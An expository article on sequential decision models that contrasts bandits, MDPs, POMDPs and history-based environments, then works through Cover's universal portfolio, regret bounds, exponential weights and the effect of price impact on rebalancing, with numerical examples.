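# Simplified sequential decision models and where they break down for general-purpose agents

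## What a model of an agent and its environment has to specify

A sequential decision model is a mathematical description of an agent, such as an investor, a chess program or a robot, that makes a series of choices and sees results along the way. The environment is everything in the model that receives the agent's actions and returns results. Economists, statisticians and control engineers have used such models since the middle of the twentieth century. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, is also based on them.

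In one of the simplest models, an investor divides money among stocks each morning, watches the prices move, and divides it again the next day. Mathematicians have proved strong results about how well such an investor can learn, even without forecasting prices. The proofs rely on the simplifying assumption that the investor's trades don't affect prices. Other models rely on other simplifications, and whether these do any harm depends on the environment the agent has to work in. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to cope with any situation.

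### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment then returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The actions and observations themselves have to meet very few conditions. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) requires at least two possible actions, since with one there would be nothing to decide, and at least one possible observation.

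The history before step t is the full record so far:

hₜ = a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁

A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent has seen. In the general case, the policy depends on the whole history hₜ, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of action aₜ given that history. Because a policy specifies how to act after every possible history, it includes how the agent learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a fixed policy can act one way on histories shorter than a hundred steps and differently on longer ones.

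The environment, in its most general form, is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the current action:

ν(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built a theory of ideal agents on this form, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, still starts from a closely related one. The environment's internal workings can be arbitrarily complex. As *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains, the agent interacts with the environment only through actions and observations, so a designer can treat it as a device that draws the next observation from a distribution.

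Policy and environment together fix the probability of any particular course of events. It is the product, over all steps k up to t, of

π(aₖ | hₖ) · ν(oₖ, rₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

The designer of an agent controls the first factor and has no say over the second.

### Horizon and discounting

The agent should collect as much reward as possible, but over what period? A horizon of m steps means that only the first m rewards count, and the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + … + rₘ. Without an end date the sum can be infinite, and then a policy that earns 2 per step looks no better than one that earns 1. Discounting removes the problem. It multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γₖ, and the weights must add up to a finite number. The value of policy π in environment ν after history hₜ is then

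V = (1/Γₜ) · E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | hₜ), where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …

E is the expected value. Dividing by Γₜ, the remaining weight, keeps a policy's value on the same scale as a single reward. Without this division, every policy's value would shrink to zero as Γₜ did.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 1 per step from now on, or nothing for ten steps and 2 per step after that. Waiting gives a higher discounted total only if 2γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.933. As γ falls towards 0, the agent becomes myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward.

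The effective horizon measures this far-sightedness as the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the remaining weight. For a share of one per cent, it is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99. Under geometric discounting the horizon never changes, but with γₖ = 1/k² it is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so the agent plans further ahead the longer it has run.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, use the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Discounting gives little weight to a disaster that is far enough in the future, while the long-run average is unaffected by any finite run of early losses.

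### Simpler models as restrictions

In ν(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ), the next observation oₜ and reward rₜ may depend on the entire history hₜ and the current action aₜ. Simpler models drop some of these dependencies.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) replaces the history with a hidden state. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees the state only through incomplete or noisy observations. This restricts which environments qualify only if the number of states is limited. Leike notes that with infinitely many states, the entire history can be the state, so every environment qualifies.

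In a Markov decision process (MDP), the observation shows the state, so the model only has to specify ν(oₜ, rₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ), the probability of the next observation and reward given the previous observation and the action. Most Atari benchmark games fit this description if the last four screens count as one observation, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

A bandit is an MDP with a single state. It has no informative observations, so its model only has to specify ν(rₜ | aₜ), a fixed reward distribution for each action.

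Portfolio selection and the related problem of expert advice, in which a learner decides each round which of several advisers to follow, make a different simplification by assuming that outcomes do not depend on the agent's past actions. The outcome oₜ (such as the day's price changes) may depend on earlier outcomes in any way, and the reward is a known function of the current action and that outcome. The models therefore do not form a single sequence from simple to general. Bandits are special cases of MDPs, and MDPs are special cases of POMDPs, but the portfolio model falls outside this sequence. It assumes that the agent has no influence on the market, but it does not require any regularity in the prices.

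Restricting the model usually makes situations repeat, so an agent can estimate probabilities by counting cases. In a bandit, the agent can pull the same lever again, and in a well-behaved MDP it returns to the same states. Full histories never repeat within a run, because each step makes the history longer. There are also too many to count case by case: with two possible actions and two possible results per step, there are 4²⁰ histories of twenty steps, more than a trillion.

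In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose dropping such structure and judging an agent only by comparisons made after the fact. Portfolio selection theory uses a similar measure called regret, which is the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the learner earned on the same sequence of events.

### Five questions on which models differ

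Five questions separate the models in this field:

1. Do the agent's actions affect what happens later?
2. How much of the situation does the agent see?
3. Does it learn what other actions would have earned?
4. Can it undo its mistakes?
5. Does it stand outside its environment?

An environment is passive if its future behaviour does not depend on the agent's past actions, and reactive if it does. Someone who bets every evening on whether it will rain tomorrow faces a passive environment, because the bets affect how much money they win or lose but not the weather. The environment is reactive when two neighbours negotiate over the cost of a fence, because each offer affects the next reply and an insult may still affect the negotiation months later.

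Hutter uses "passive" in the same way. Researchers in online learning, the study of algorithms that decide round by round as data arrive, speak of adversaries instead. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses the whole sequence of losses in advance, and an adaptive adversary as one whose losses each day may depend on the learner's earlier actions.

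A passive environment can still be difficult, since the weather changes with the seasons and an oblivious adversary may have picked the worst possible sequence in advance. A reactive environment need not be hostile. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Lyft's program for matching drivers to riders, in which every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The paper distinguishes changes that an agent causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as seasons or ageing hardware. An agent whose results are getting worse cannot always tell from its record which kind of change is responsible.

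A good policy needs memory when the current observation leaves out something that matters. Leike gives the example of a shopper in a supermarket, who cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it.

After a wet day, the rain bettor can also work out what every possible bet would have paid, whereas the negotiator never finds out what a lower offer would have brought. A passive environment does not guarantee this knowledge. A gambler at a row of slot machines learns nothing about the levers they don't pull, even though pulling one lever does not alter the others.

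In a reactive environment, even a full report on the alternatives can mislead. Poland and Hutter observe in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* that the learner needs to know how an adviser would do from the learner's current position, after the learner's own past actions, not just how the adviser would have done if followed from the beginning.

Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, including mistakes, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward. A trap is a situation from which the agent can no longer reach the reward it could have had before. Video games have no lasting traps because a lost game resets, returning the agent and its environment to a starting state. A robot that has driven off a cliff has no such reset.

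The last question is easy to overlook because the loop seems to settle it. Only actions, observations and rewards pass between the agent and the environment. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for programs that play chess or Go. But a robot's computer is in the same world as the cliff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies embedded agents, which are part of the environment they act on and are made of the same stuff.

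### General-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent is meant to pursue many goals in situations its designers have not listed in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality, which runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game, to the entire range of human cognitive tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the aim as a single policy that earns high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks, some of which the agent may never have encountered. It adds that real environments may be hard to reset and lack accurate simulators.

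A person checks that a specialised system's model fits. A fund manager who trades small sums in heavily traded shares can assume that the trades don't affect prices, and can revisit that assumption when the fund grows. A chess programmer knows that the whole board is visible and that a blunder loses one game. Where the fit is good, a richer model may add nothing. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers engine that has provably solved its game, so further learning could not raise its win rate.

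Nobody can make this check in advance for a general-purpose agent, because nobody has a list of the situations it will face. The agent may bet on the weather in the morning and negotiate in the afternoon, and it has to infer from its history which kind of environment it is in.

An agent sometimes has to act before its history shows which environment it is in. Suppose one neighbour respects a hard opening offer and another will never speak again to anyone who makes one. The histories before the first offer are identical, and a policy is a function of the history, so the agent must open the same way with both neighbours, and no policy is best with both. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment from a given class, and deliberately leaves open how to weigh gains in one environment against losses in another.

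The most general form of model is hardly ever wrong, but without further structure it gives the agent nothing to learn from. The agent therefore has to assume something, and some wrong assumptions do far more harm than others. Cohen and colleagues compare two common assumptions. Algorithms designed for noise that follows a bell curve often do only slightly worse on real noise, but algorithms designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophe.

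The table gives each model in its standard form, but there are variants, such as bandits whose payouts depend on earlier pulls. An MDP may contain traps, though many learning guarantees for MDPs assume it does not.

| Model | Actions affect what happens later? | What the agent sees | Learns what other actions would have earned? | Can undo mistakes? | Outside its environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
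| Portfolio selection, expert advice | No | Each outcome in full, after choosing | Yes | Losses remain, but the next round is unaffected | Yes |
| Bandits | No | Only its own reward | No | Same as above | Yes |
| MDPs | Yes, through the state | The full state | No | Often assumed | Yes |
| POMDPs | Yes, through a hidden state | Partial or noisy signs of the state | No | Often assumed | Yes |
| History-based environments | Yes, possibly for ever | Observations and rewards only | No | Not guaranteed | Yes |
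| Embedded agents | Yes, including effects on the agent itself | A small part of a world larger than itself | No | Not guaranteed | No |

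## The portfolio selection problem and what it shows about learning

An investor who redistributes money among several assets every day faces a passive environment if the trades are too small to move prices. Prices may still change in any way.

Suppose there are m assets. The price relative xₜ,ᵢ of asset i on day t is its closing price divided by its previous closing price, so 1.02 means a rise of two per cent. Before the day's prices are known, the investor chooses a portfolio bₜ, which is a list of m fractions giving the share of wealth in each asset. The fractions add up to 1 and none is negative, which rules out borrowing. Over the day, wealth grows by the factor

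bₜ·xₜ = bₜ,₁xₜ,₁ + … + bₜ,ₘxₜ,ₘ

An investor who starts with 1 therefore has, after n days,

Sₙ = (b₁·x₁)(b₂·x₂) … (bₙ·xₙ)

In the interaction loop, the portfolio is the action, the price relatives are the observation, and the reward is ln(bₜ·xₜ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so maximizing total reward maximizes final wealth. Li and Hoi (2012), in *Online Portfolio Selection*, note that the standard model ignores trading costs, lets the investor trade any quantity at the closing price, and assumes that no strategy affects the market.

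### Constant rebalanced portfolios

A constant rebalanced portfolio restores the same fixed division of wealth among assets in every period. This takes a lot of trading because price changes push the fractions away from their targets. With a fixed division b, wealth after n days is Sₙ(b) = (b·x₁)(b·x₂) … (b·xₙ).

Li and Hoi illustrate the effect of rebalancing with a market that Cover and Gluss devised in 1986. One asset is cash, which never changes in value. The other is a stock that doubles on the first day, halves on the second, and keeps alternating. The stock returns to its starting price every two days, so holding either asset alone gains nothing over a full cycle.

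Suppose an investor starts with $1 and keeps half in each asset. On the first day the 50 cents in the stock become $1, for a total of $1.50. The investor sells 25 cents' worth of stock to have 75 cents in each. On the second day the stock halves, which leaves 75 cents in cash and 37.5 cents in stock, a total of $1.125. Wealth has grown by a factor of 9/8 in two days, although neither asset has gained anything. Ten such cycles multiply wealth by (9/8)¹⁰, or about 3.25.

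An investor who keeps a fraction b of their wealth in the stock multiplies that wealth by (1 + b)(1 − b/2) = 1 + b(1 − b)/2 per cycle, which is largest at b = 1/2.

| Strategy | Wealth after 2 days | Wealth after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| All cash, or all stock | 1 | 1 |
| Buy half of each and never trade again | 1 | 1 |
| Rebalance to one quarter stock | 1.094 | 2.45 |
| Rebalance to one half stock | 1.125 | 3.25 |
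| Rebalance to three quarters stock | 1.094 | 2.45 |

The profit comes from selling after each rise and buying after each fall. If the stock doubled every day instead, rebalancing would reduce the gain. Two days of doubling turn $1 of stock into $4, while the equal split yields $2.25 with rebalancing and $2.50 without. The best fixed division therefore depends on future prices.

Cover proposed measuring an investor against that division anyway. Let S*ₙ be the wealth of the best constant rebalanced portfolio, chosen after all n days of prices are known. Cover (1996), in *Universal Portfolios*, which first appeared in 1991, points out that S*ₙ is at least the wealth from the best single stock, since holding one stock is a constant rebalanced portfolio with everything in that stock. S*ₙ is therefore also at least any average over the stocks. Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios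 with Side Information*, give a second reason for the choice. If each day's price relatives are independent draws from one distribution, some constant rebalanced portfolio has the highest growth rate that any strategy can reach.

### The universal portfolio

It's not obvious that past prices can help if future prices are arbitrary. Cover and Ordentlich concede that for any investment rule, some price sequence makes it hold the worst stocks every day. But they aim to stay close to S*ₙ, not to guarantee a profit, and a sequence in which the best stock changes often enough to ruin the investor is also bad for every fixed division.

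Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, approach Cover's method through an easier problem, keeping up with the best single stock. An investor can split the money equally among m stocks and leave it there. The share in the best stock alone is then worth 1/m of what the investor would have had by putting all the money in it.

The universal portfolio does the same with constant rebalanced portfolios instead of stocks. It works as if the investor split the starting money equally among fund managers, one for every possible division b. Each manager rebalances to their own b every day, and no money moves between managers. The investor's portfolio is the managers' combined holdings.

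In practice the investor only has to work out the combined holdings. After t days the manager with division b has a sum proportional to Sₜ(b), so the next day's portfolio is an average of all divisions, weighted by performance so far:

b̂ₜ₊₁ = avg[b Sₜ(b)] / avg[Sₜ(b)]

Here avg is the plain average over all possible divisions b. On the first day all managers have the same amount, so the portfolio puts 1/m in each asset.

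In Cover and Gluss's market, the investor starts with half in the stock and has 3/2 after the first day. The managers who hold more stock now have more money, so the weighted average rises to 5/9 in the stock. The stock then halves, and the larger holding increases the loss. The second day's factor is 1 − 5/18 = 13/18, and wealth falls to 3/2 × 13/18 = 13/12.

The same number comes out much faster as the average wealth of all the managers, that is, the average of 1 + b(1 − b)/2 over b between 0 and 1. This works in any market. By the definition of b̂ₜ, the growth factor on day t is

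b̂ₜ·xₜ = avg[Sₜ₋₁(b)(b·xₜ)] / avg[Sₜ₋₁(b)] = avg[Sₜ(b)] / avg[Sₜ₋₁(b)]

When the investor multiplies the factors for all n days, each numerator cancels against the next day's denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator, which is 1. The universal portfolio's final wealth Ŝₙ is therefore exactly avg[Sₙ(b)], the average wealth of all constant rebalanced portfolios. After 20 days in the example, this average is about 2.34, compared with 3.25 for the best constant rebalanced portfolio.

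The order of the days doesn't affect this average, because each Sₙ(b) is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order. If the stock halves first and doubles second, the investor holds 4/9 in stock on the second day instead of 5/9 and still finishes with 13/12. Cover concluded that the crash of 1929 would have reduced final wealth no more than the same bad days scattered among the good ones. The order does affect the daily portfolios and the investor's wealth before the last day.

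### How far it can fall behind

An average can be far below the maximum, so the method needs a further argument. Blum and Kalai found a short one based on the fact that similar portfolios earn similar amounts.

Let b* be the best division in hindsight. Some managers use a division of the form (1 − α)b* + αz, where z is any division and α is small. Each of them has a fraction 1 − α of their money divided exactly as b* requires. Whatever the rest does, their money is multiplied each day by at least 1 − α times the factor b* achieves, and over n days by at least (1 − α)ⁿ times the factor b* achieves over the same period.

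These managers are a scaled-down copy of the whole set of divisions. That set has m − 1 dimensions, since the last fraction follows from the others, so the copy makes up a share αᵐ⁻¹ of the whole. Counting only their money gives

Ŝₙ ≥ αᵐ⁻¹(1 − α)ⁿ S*ₙ

This is true for every α, and α = 1/(n + 1) is a convenient choice because (1 − α)ⁿ is then greater than 1/e. Taking logarithms,

ln S*ₙ − ln Ŝₙ ≤ (m − 1) ln(n + 1) + 1

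The left side is the shortfall in log wealth. It grows at most as fast as the logarithm of the number of days, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero. With two assets, that average is at most about 0.8 per cent over 1,000 days and 0.1 per cent over 10,000.

The gap in money can still be large. Cover's original analysis includes an estimate of Ŝₙ/S*ₙ for long runs. In the market of Cover and Gluss, this estimate gives the universal portfolio about 12 per cent as much money as the best fixed portfolio after 1,000 days, even though their growth rates are close, at 5.84 and 6.07 per cent a day.

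Cover and Ordentlich proved a better bound for a version that gives more of the starting money to managers with lopsided divisions. Its wealth is always at least S*ₙ divided by 2(n + 1)⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ᐟ², which roughly halves the shortfall in log wealth. Orabona notes in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) that this guarantee is within a constant of the best possible.

The hardest markets are very simple ones that resemble horse races, in which one asset pays out each day and all the others become worthless. In such a market, Cover's original universal portfolio bets on each horse in proportion to one plus its number of wins so far. If the first of two horses has won seven of ten races, the method puts 8/12 of its money on that horse. It is estimating winning frequencies by counting, even though nothing guarantees that those frequencies will persist.

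The method's practical weakness was the amount of computation it required. With m stocks and n days, the number of steps in the exact calculation that Cover and Ordentlich described grows like nᵐ⁻¹, or 10²⁷ for ten stocks and 1,000 days. Blum and Kalai's shortcut picks some constant rebalanced portfolios at random and divides the money among them. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (2018) reports that earlier efficient versions had running times as high as n¹⁴m⁴, which it set out to reduce. In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022) reached nearly the same guarantee as Cover with a different algorithm that needs on the order of m²(n + m) steps a day, or about 100,000 for ten stocks and 1,000 days.

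### Cover's tests on real prices

Cover tried the method on pairs of stocks from the New York Stock Exchange over the 22 years to 1985. In the best-known test, Iroquois Brands rose by a factor of 8.9 and Kin Ark by a factor of 4.1. The best constant rebalanced portfolio, with 55 per cent in Iroquois, grew by a factor of 73.6. The universal portfolio grew by a factor of 38.7, or about 18 per cent a year, compared with 10.5 per cent for Iroquois alone.

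Cover chose this pair for its volatility, but an investor in 1963 would not have known which two stocks to pick. The calculation also ignored trading costs, even though the strategy trades every day. The universal portfolio also did well with Commercial Metals and Kin Ark, growing by a factor of 78.5 while the stocks grew by factors of 52.0 and 4.1. It barely beat IBM and Coca-Cola, which moved almost in lockstep and so left little to gain from rebalancing. Cover expected it to far outperform every individual stock only if the best rebalanced portfolio contains at least two stocks, and warned that this might take a long time.

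The theorem explains little of these results. For two stocks and about 5,500 trading days, Cover and Ordentlich's bound allows final wealth to be up to 148 times smaller than that of the best rebalanced portfolio. For Iroquois and Kin Ark, it would have guaranteed the investor only about half of the starting money. The universal portfolio's final wealth was only 1.9 times smaller than the best rebalanced portfolio's. This good result came from how the two stocks' prices moved, which a worst-case guarantee does not take into account.

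### External regret

The shortfall ln S*ₙ − ln Ŝₙ is the investor's regret, or external regret, measured in log wealth. External regret is the best fixed choice's total on the recorded sequence of events minus the learner's total. Because both totals are calculated from the recorded prices, the measure leaves out how the market might have responded if the investor had traded differently.

In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains why researchers needed such a measure. If data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a forecaster's quality is its expected error under that distribution. When the data can come from any source, there may be no such distribution, and then expected error has no meaning. Researchers can still add up the learner's actual losses and compare them with those of a fixed alternative.

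An algorithm learns in this sense if its regret per round goes to zero on every sequence. Such an algorithm can still do badly. If every asset loses half its value, the investor loses half their wealth but has zero regret. Regret can also be negative, because a learner that changes its choices may beat every fixed choice.

### Expert advice and exponential weights

The same idea works for problems that don't involve money. Suppose N experts give advice in each of T rounds, and following expert k in a given round results in a loss between 0 and 1. The learner gives each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and its loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. It then sees the losses of all the experts, including those it gave little weight.

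The obvious rule, following whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far, can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example. Suppose the first expert's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the second's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the expert in the lead always loses 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in almost every round, while each expert does so in only about half of them, and the regret after T rounds is about T/2.

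The exponential weights rule, also called Hedge, changes its mind more gradually. If Lₖ is expert k's total loss so far, the expert's weight is proportional to

exp(−ηLₖ)

where η is a positive number called the learning rate. A bad round reduces an expert's weight by a factor but never to zero. With a very large η the rule turns into following the leader, and with a very small one it hardly learns.

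The proof that this works resembles the one for the universal portfolio. Define the mix loss of a round as −(1/η) times the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts. As with the growth factors earlier, the terms cancel from one round to the next, and the total mix loss over all T rounds is

−(1/η) ln[(1/N)(exp(−ηL₁) + … + exp(−ηL_N))]

The sum in the inner brackets is at least as large as the best expert's own term. The total mix loss is therefore at most the best expert's loss plus (ln N)/η. The learner's real loss is a little higher than the mix loss, but for losses between 0 and 1 the difference is at most η/8 per round. Adding the two parts gives

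regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A higher learning rate makes the first term smaller and the second larger. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound √(T ln N / 2).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.061, and an expert whose total loss is 50 higher than another's has about a twentieth of the other's weight. The regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round, on any sequence of losses. The number of experts has little effect on this bound, which rises only to about 215 with 10,000 experts. The learner has to know T in advance to set η this way. If it doesn't, it can guess a length and restart with double the guess whenever it reaches the end, which makes the constant in the bound somewhat larger.

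*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the small regret of exponential weights "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". Cover's method is the special case in which each division b is an expert whose loss is minus the logarithm of its growth factor, and η is 1. The weight exp(−total loss) is then Sₜ(b), the manager's wealth.

The portfolio bound grows with ln n, while the general one grows with √T, because an investor owns a mixture of the managers' holdings. The mix loss therefore equals the investor's actual loss, and the η/8 penalty disappears. If an investor splits money equally among 100 managers and leaves it there, the shortfall in log wealth against the best of them is at most ln 100, about 4.6, however long the money stays invested.

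### Bandits and contextual bandits

A bandit is the same problem with less feedback, since the learner sees only the result of its own choice. Cesa-Bianchi's example is a program that assigns one of ten labels to each item it receives. With full feedback, the program is told the correct label after every guess, but with bandit feedback it is told only whether its guess was right, so a wrong guess leaves nine possible labels.

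The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler in front of N machines wants to play the best one, but has to spend money on the others to find out which it is. This conflict between trying poorly known options and using the best one so far is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The investor in Cover's model does not face this trade-off, because owning a stock teaches the investor nothing extra about it.

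A learner can adapt exponential weights to bandits by estimating the losses it doesn't observe. It picks one option at random according to the weights. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that option, and enters zero for all the others. If an option has probability 0.1 and loss 0.6, its estimated loss is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.6.

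These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and the noise increases regret. The standard bound on expected regret for this algorithm, known as Exp3, is √(2TN ln N). For 100 options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 3,035, twenty times the bound with full feedback. The regret per round still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the bound now rises much faster with the number of options.

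In a contextual bandit, the learner also gets some information before each choice. A clinic might see a patient's records, choose one of several treatments and observe how that patient does, without learning how another treatment would have worked. The fair comparison is between the clinic's choices and those of the best rule for choosing treatments from records, since no single treatment suits everyone.

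Cover and Ordentlich solved a version of this for investors, who have full feedback. Suppose a signal takes one of k values each morning. The investor runs a separate universal portfolio for each value, and the bound on the shortfall is about k times as large. This doesn't help if the signal rarely repeats, as with patients' records, because each learner would get only one or two cases. The learner then has to generalise from similar cases, which requires an assumption about which cases are similar.

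Bhatt, Ryu and Kim (2023), in *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information*, studied investors with signals that can take any value in a continuous range. They compared these investors with the best rule from a limited class of rules for sorting signals into groups. For some such classes, no strategy can keep up with the best rule on every possible sequence of signals. Their own strategy works for arbitrary prices, provided the signals come from a sufficiently regular random process.

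*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) covers these problems in order of difficulty, from online prediction through bandits and contextual bandits to reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices also affect the situations it faces later.

### Learning without statistical assumptions

The older theory of growth investing, which goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, tells an investor how to bet when the probabilities are known. Cover's investor does not need to know the probabilities or even assume they exist. The guarantee holds for every sequence, so choosing the wrong model of the market cannot make it fail.

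This generality reduces growth only slightly when prices follow a simple pattern. Cover showed that if the daily price relatives are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the best division is unique and includes every stock, the universal portfolio's growth rate approaches that of an investor who knew the distribution from the start.

The proofs use nothing specific to finance, so researchers have also applied the algorithm to other problems. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) applies it to forecasts with a margin of error. The margins should contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, say 90 per cent, even if the data change in unforeseen ways. The paper turns this into a problem of investing in two imaginary stocks, where low regret for the investor means that the margins contain the true value about as often as intended.

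All these guarantees depend on a modest standard of comparison, because no method can keep up with perfect foresight on every sequence. In the market of Cover and Gluss, someone who held the stock only on the days it doubled would have 1,024 times the starting money after 20 days, while the best constant rebalanced portfolio would have 3.25 times the starting money.

Investment rules also cannot match comparison portfolios with much smaller advantages. Blum and Kalai considered a portfolio that has fixed target proportions but can choose, with hindsight, which days to rebalance. In their example, one of two stocks, chosen at random each day, becomes nearly worthless while the other keeps its price. An investor without foresight loses about half of the remaining wealth per day on average. Choosing the rebalancing days with hindsight reduces the loss to about a quarter, and no investment rule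 can make up the difference.

In *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an algorithm's regret when it competes with a portfolio that changes over time. If the comparison portfolio switches S times, their algorithm's regret is at most of order m(1 + S) ln(mn), so each switch adds about as much regret as learning a fixed portfolio from scratch. They also measured change by P, the sum of all the movements in the comparison portfolio's fractions. For a given P, there are markets in which every algorithm has regret of order √(mnP), up to a limit proportional to n. If a portfolio moves by the same small amount every day, P is proportional to n, so the regret per day need not shrink however long the investor goes on learning.

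## The assumption that trades do not move prices

The universal portfolio's guarantee holds for every price sequence, but it takes the sequence as given. Li and Hoi list this among the standard model's assumptions: "we assume market behavior is not affected by any portfolio selection strategy." The model sets price impact, the change in a price caused by the investor's own trades, to zero. This makes the market a passive environment, which has three useful consequences.

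### What the assumption makes possible

If trades don't move prices, the day's price relatives would have been the same whatever the investor had held. Anyone with a record of them can work out what any other strategy would have earned, so the investor never has to try a portfolio to learn how well it does. The universal portfolio relies on this. It weights the portfolios of imaginary fund managers by the money each manager would have had at the recorded prices. Real managers trading on a large scale would change the prices that the others paid.

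The assumption also makes the myopic choice optimal for an investor who maximises expected log wealth. Log wealth is the sum of the daily terms ln(bₜ·xₜ). Each portfolio bₜ appears in only one term and does not affect later prices, so the investor can choose it as if that day were the last. This result also depends on the logarithm. Someone who needs $1 million by a certain date, and gains nothing from having more, has to consider their current wealth and the number of days left.

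Finally, past choices never alter future opportunities. An investor who loses half their money on Monday can still earn the same percentage returns from Tuesday on as if they had lost nothing. If they hold the same portfolios they would have held anyway, they finish with exactly half as much money. Unless a mistake loses everything, it reduces final wealth only by the same proportion as the initial loss.

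### A worked example

In the previous section's hypothetical market, cash keeps its value and a stock's quoted price alternates daily between $1 and $2. Suppose the investor sells at a fraction d below the quoted price and buys at a fraction d above it.

The investor starts with 50 cents in each asset, and the stock doubles to $1. Selling stock with a quoted value of s brings in s(1 − d) in cash. The two holdings are equal when

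1 − s = 0.5 + s(1 − d)

which gives s = 0.5/(2 − d) and leaves (1.5 − d)/(2 − d) in each asset. The stock then halves, and the investor buys some back at 1 + d times the quoted price. The same reasoning shows that total wealth after the two days is

(1.5 − d)(3 + d) / ((2 − d)(2 + d)) = (4.5 − 1.5d − d²) / (4 − d²)

This growth factor is 1.125 at d = 0, as before, and about 1.088 at d = 0.1. At d = 1/3 it is exactly 1. The investor then sells at two thirds of $2 and buys at four thirds of $1, which is the same price, so rebalancing makes no profit.

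A richer investor makes larger trades and gets worse prices. Suppose d is proportional to wealth, starting at 1 per cent for an investor with $1 million. The investor's wealth then stops growing at about $33 million, where d reaches 1/3. In the table, d is recalculated every two days and the stock is valued at its quoted price.

| Day | Wealth without price impact | Wealth if d grows with wealth |
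|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $3.25 million | $3.06 million |
| 40 | $10.5 million | $8.4 million |
| 100 | $361 million | $31.4 million |

The two columns are so close for the first 20 days that the investor might not notice the error, but after 100 days the model without impact overstates wealth by a factor of more than 11.

External regret computed from quoted prices can be zero even when the investor's wealth has stopped growing. At those prices, the equal split grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days and is the best constant rebalanced portfolio, so an investor who holds it has no regret. If regret is computed from the investor's actual wealth instead, it rises by ln(9/8), or about 0.118, every two days, but the benchmark is then a growth rate that no investor of that size could achieve.

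If d depends only on the amount the investor rebalances, a better policy is to rebalance about $17 million and set the profits aside in cash. This earns roughly $1.05 million every two days, with no limit on the total. To find this policy, the investor has to know how d changes with the size of their trades, and the record of quoted prices doesn't contain that information.

### From commissions to lasting impact

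If d is the same for trades of every size, it is a proportional transaction cost, like a broker's commission. The investor still doesn't affect quoted prices, but yesterday's holdings now matter because the fee depends on how much money the investor has to move.

Blum and Kalai showed that Cover's method survives this change if the managers' weights reflect their wealth after commission. In their original argument, a manager who differs from the best portfolio in only a small share α of the money achieves at least 1 − α times its daily growth factor. With a commission rate c, the manager pays at most an extra share cα each day, so the multiple becomes (1 − α)(1 − cα), which is at least (1 − α)¹⁺ᶜ. The effect on the guarantee is the same as lengthening the market from n days to (1 + c)n. The method's wealth is therefore at least that of the best constant rebalanced portfolio divided by

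((1 + c)n + 1)ᵐ⁻¹

For two stocks, 5,500 days and a 2 per cent charge on both purchases and sales (c = 0.04), the divisor rises only from 5,501 to 5,721.

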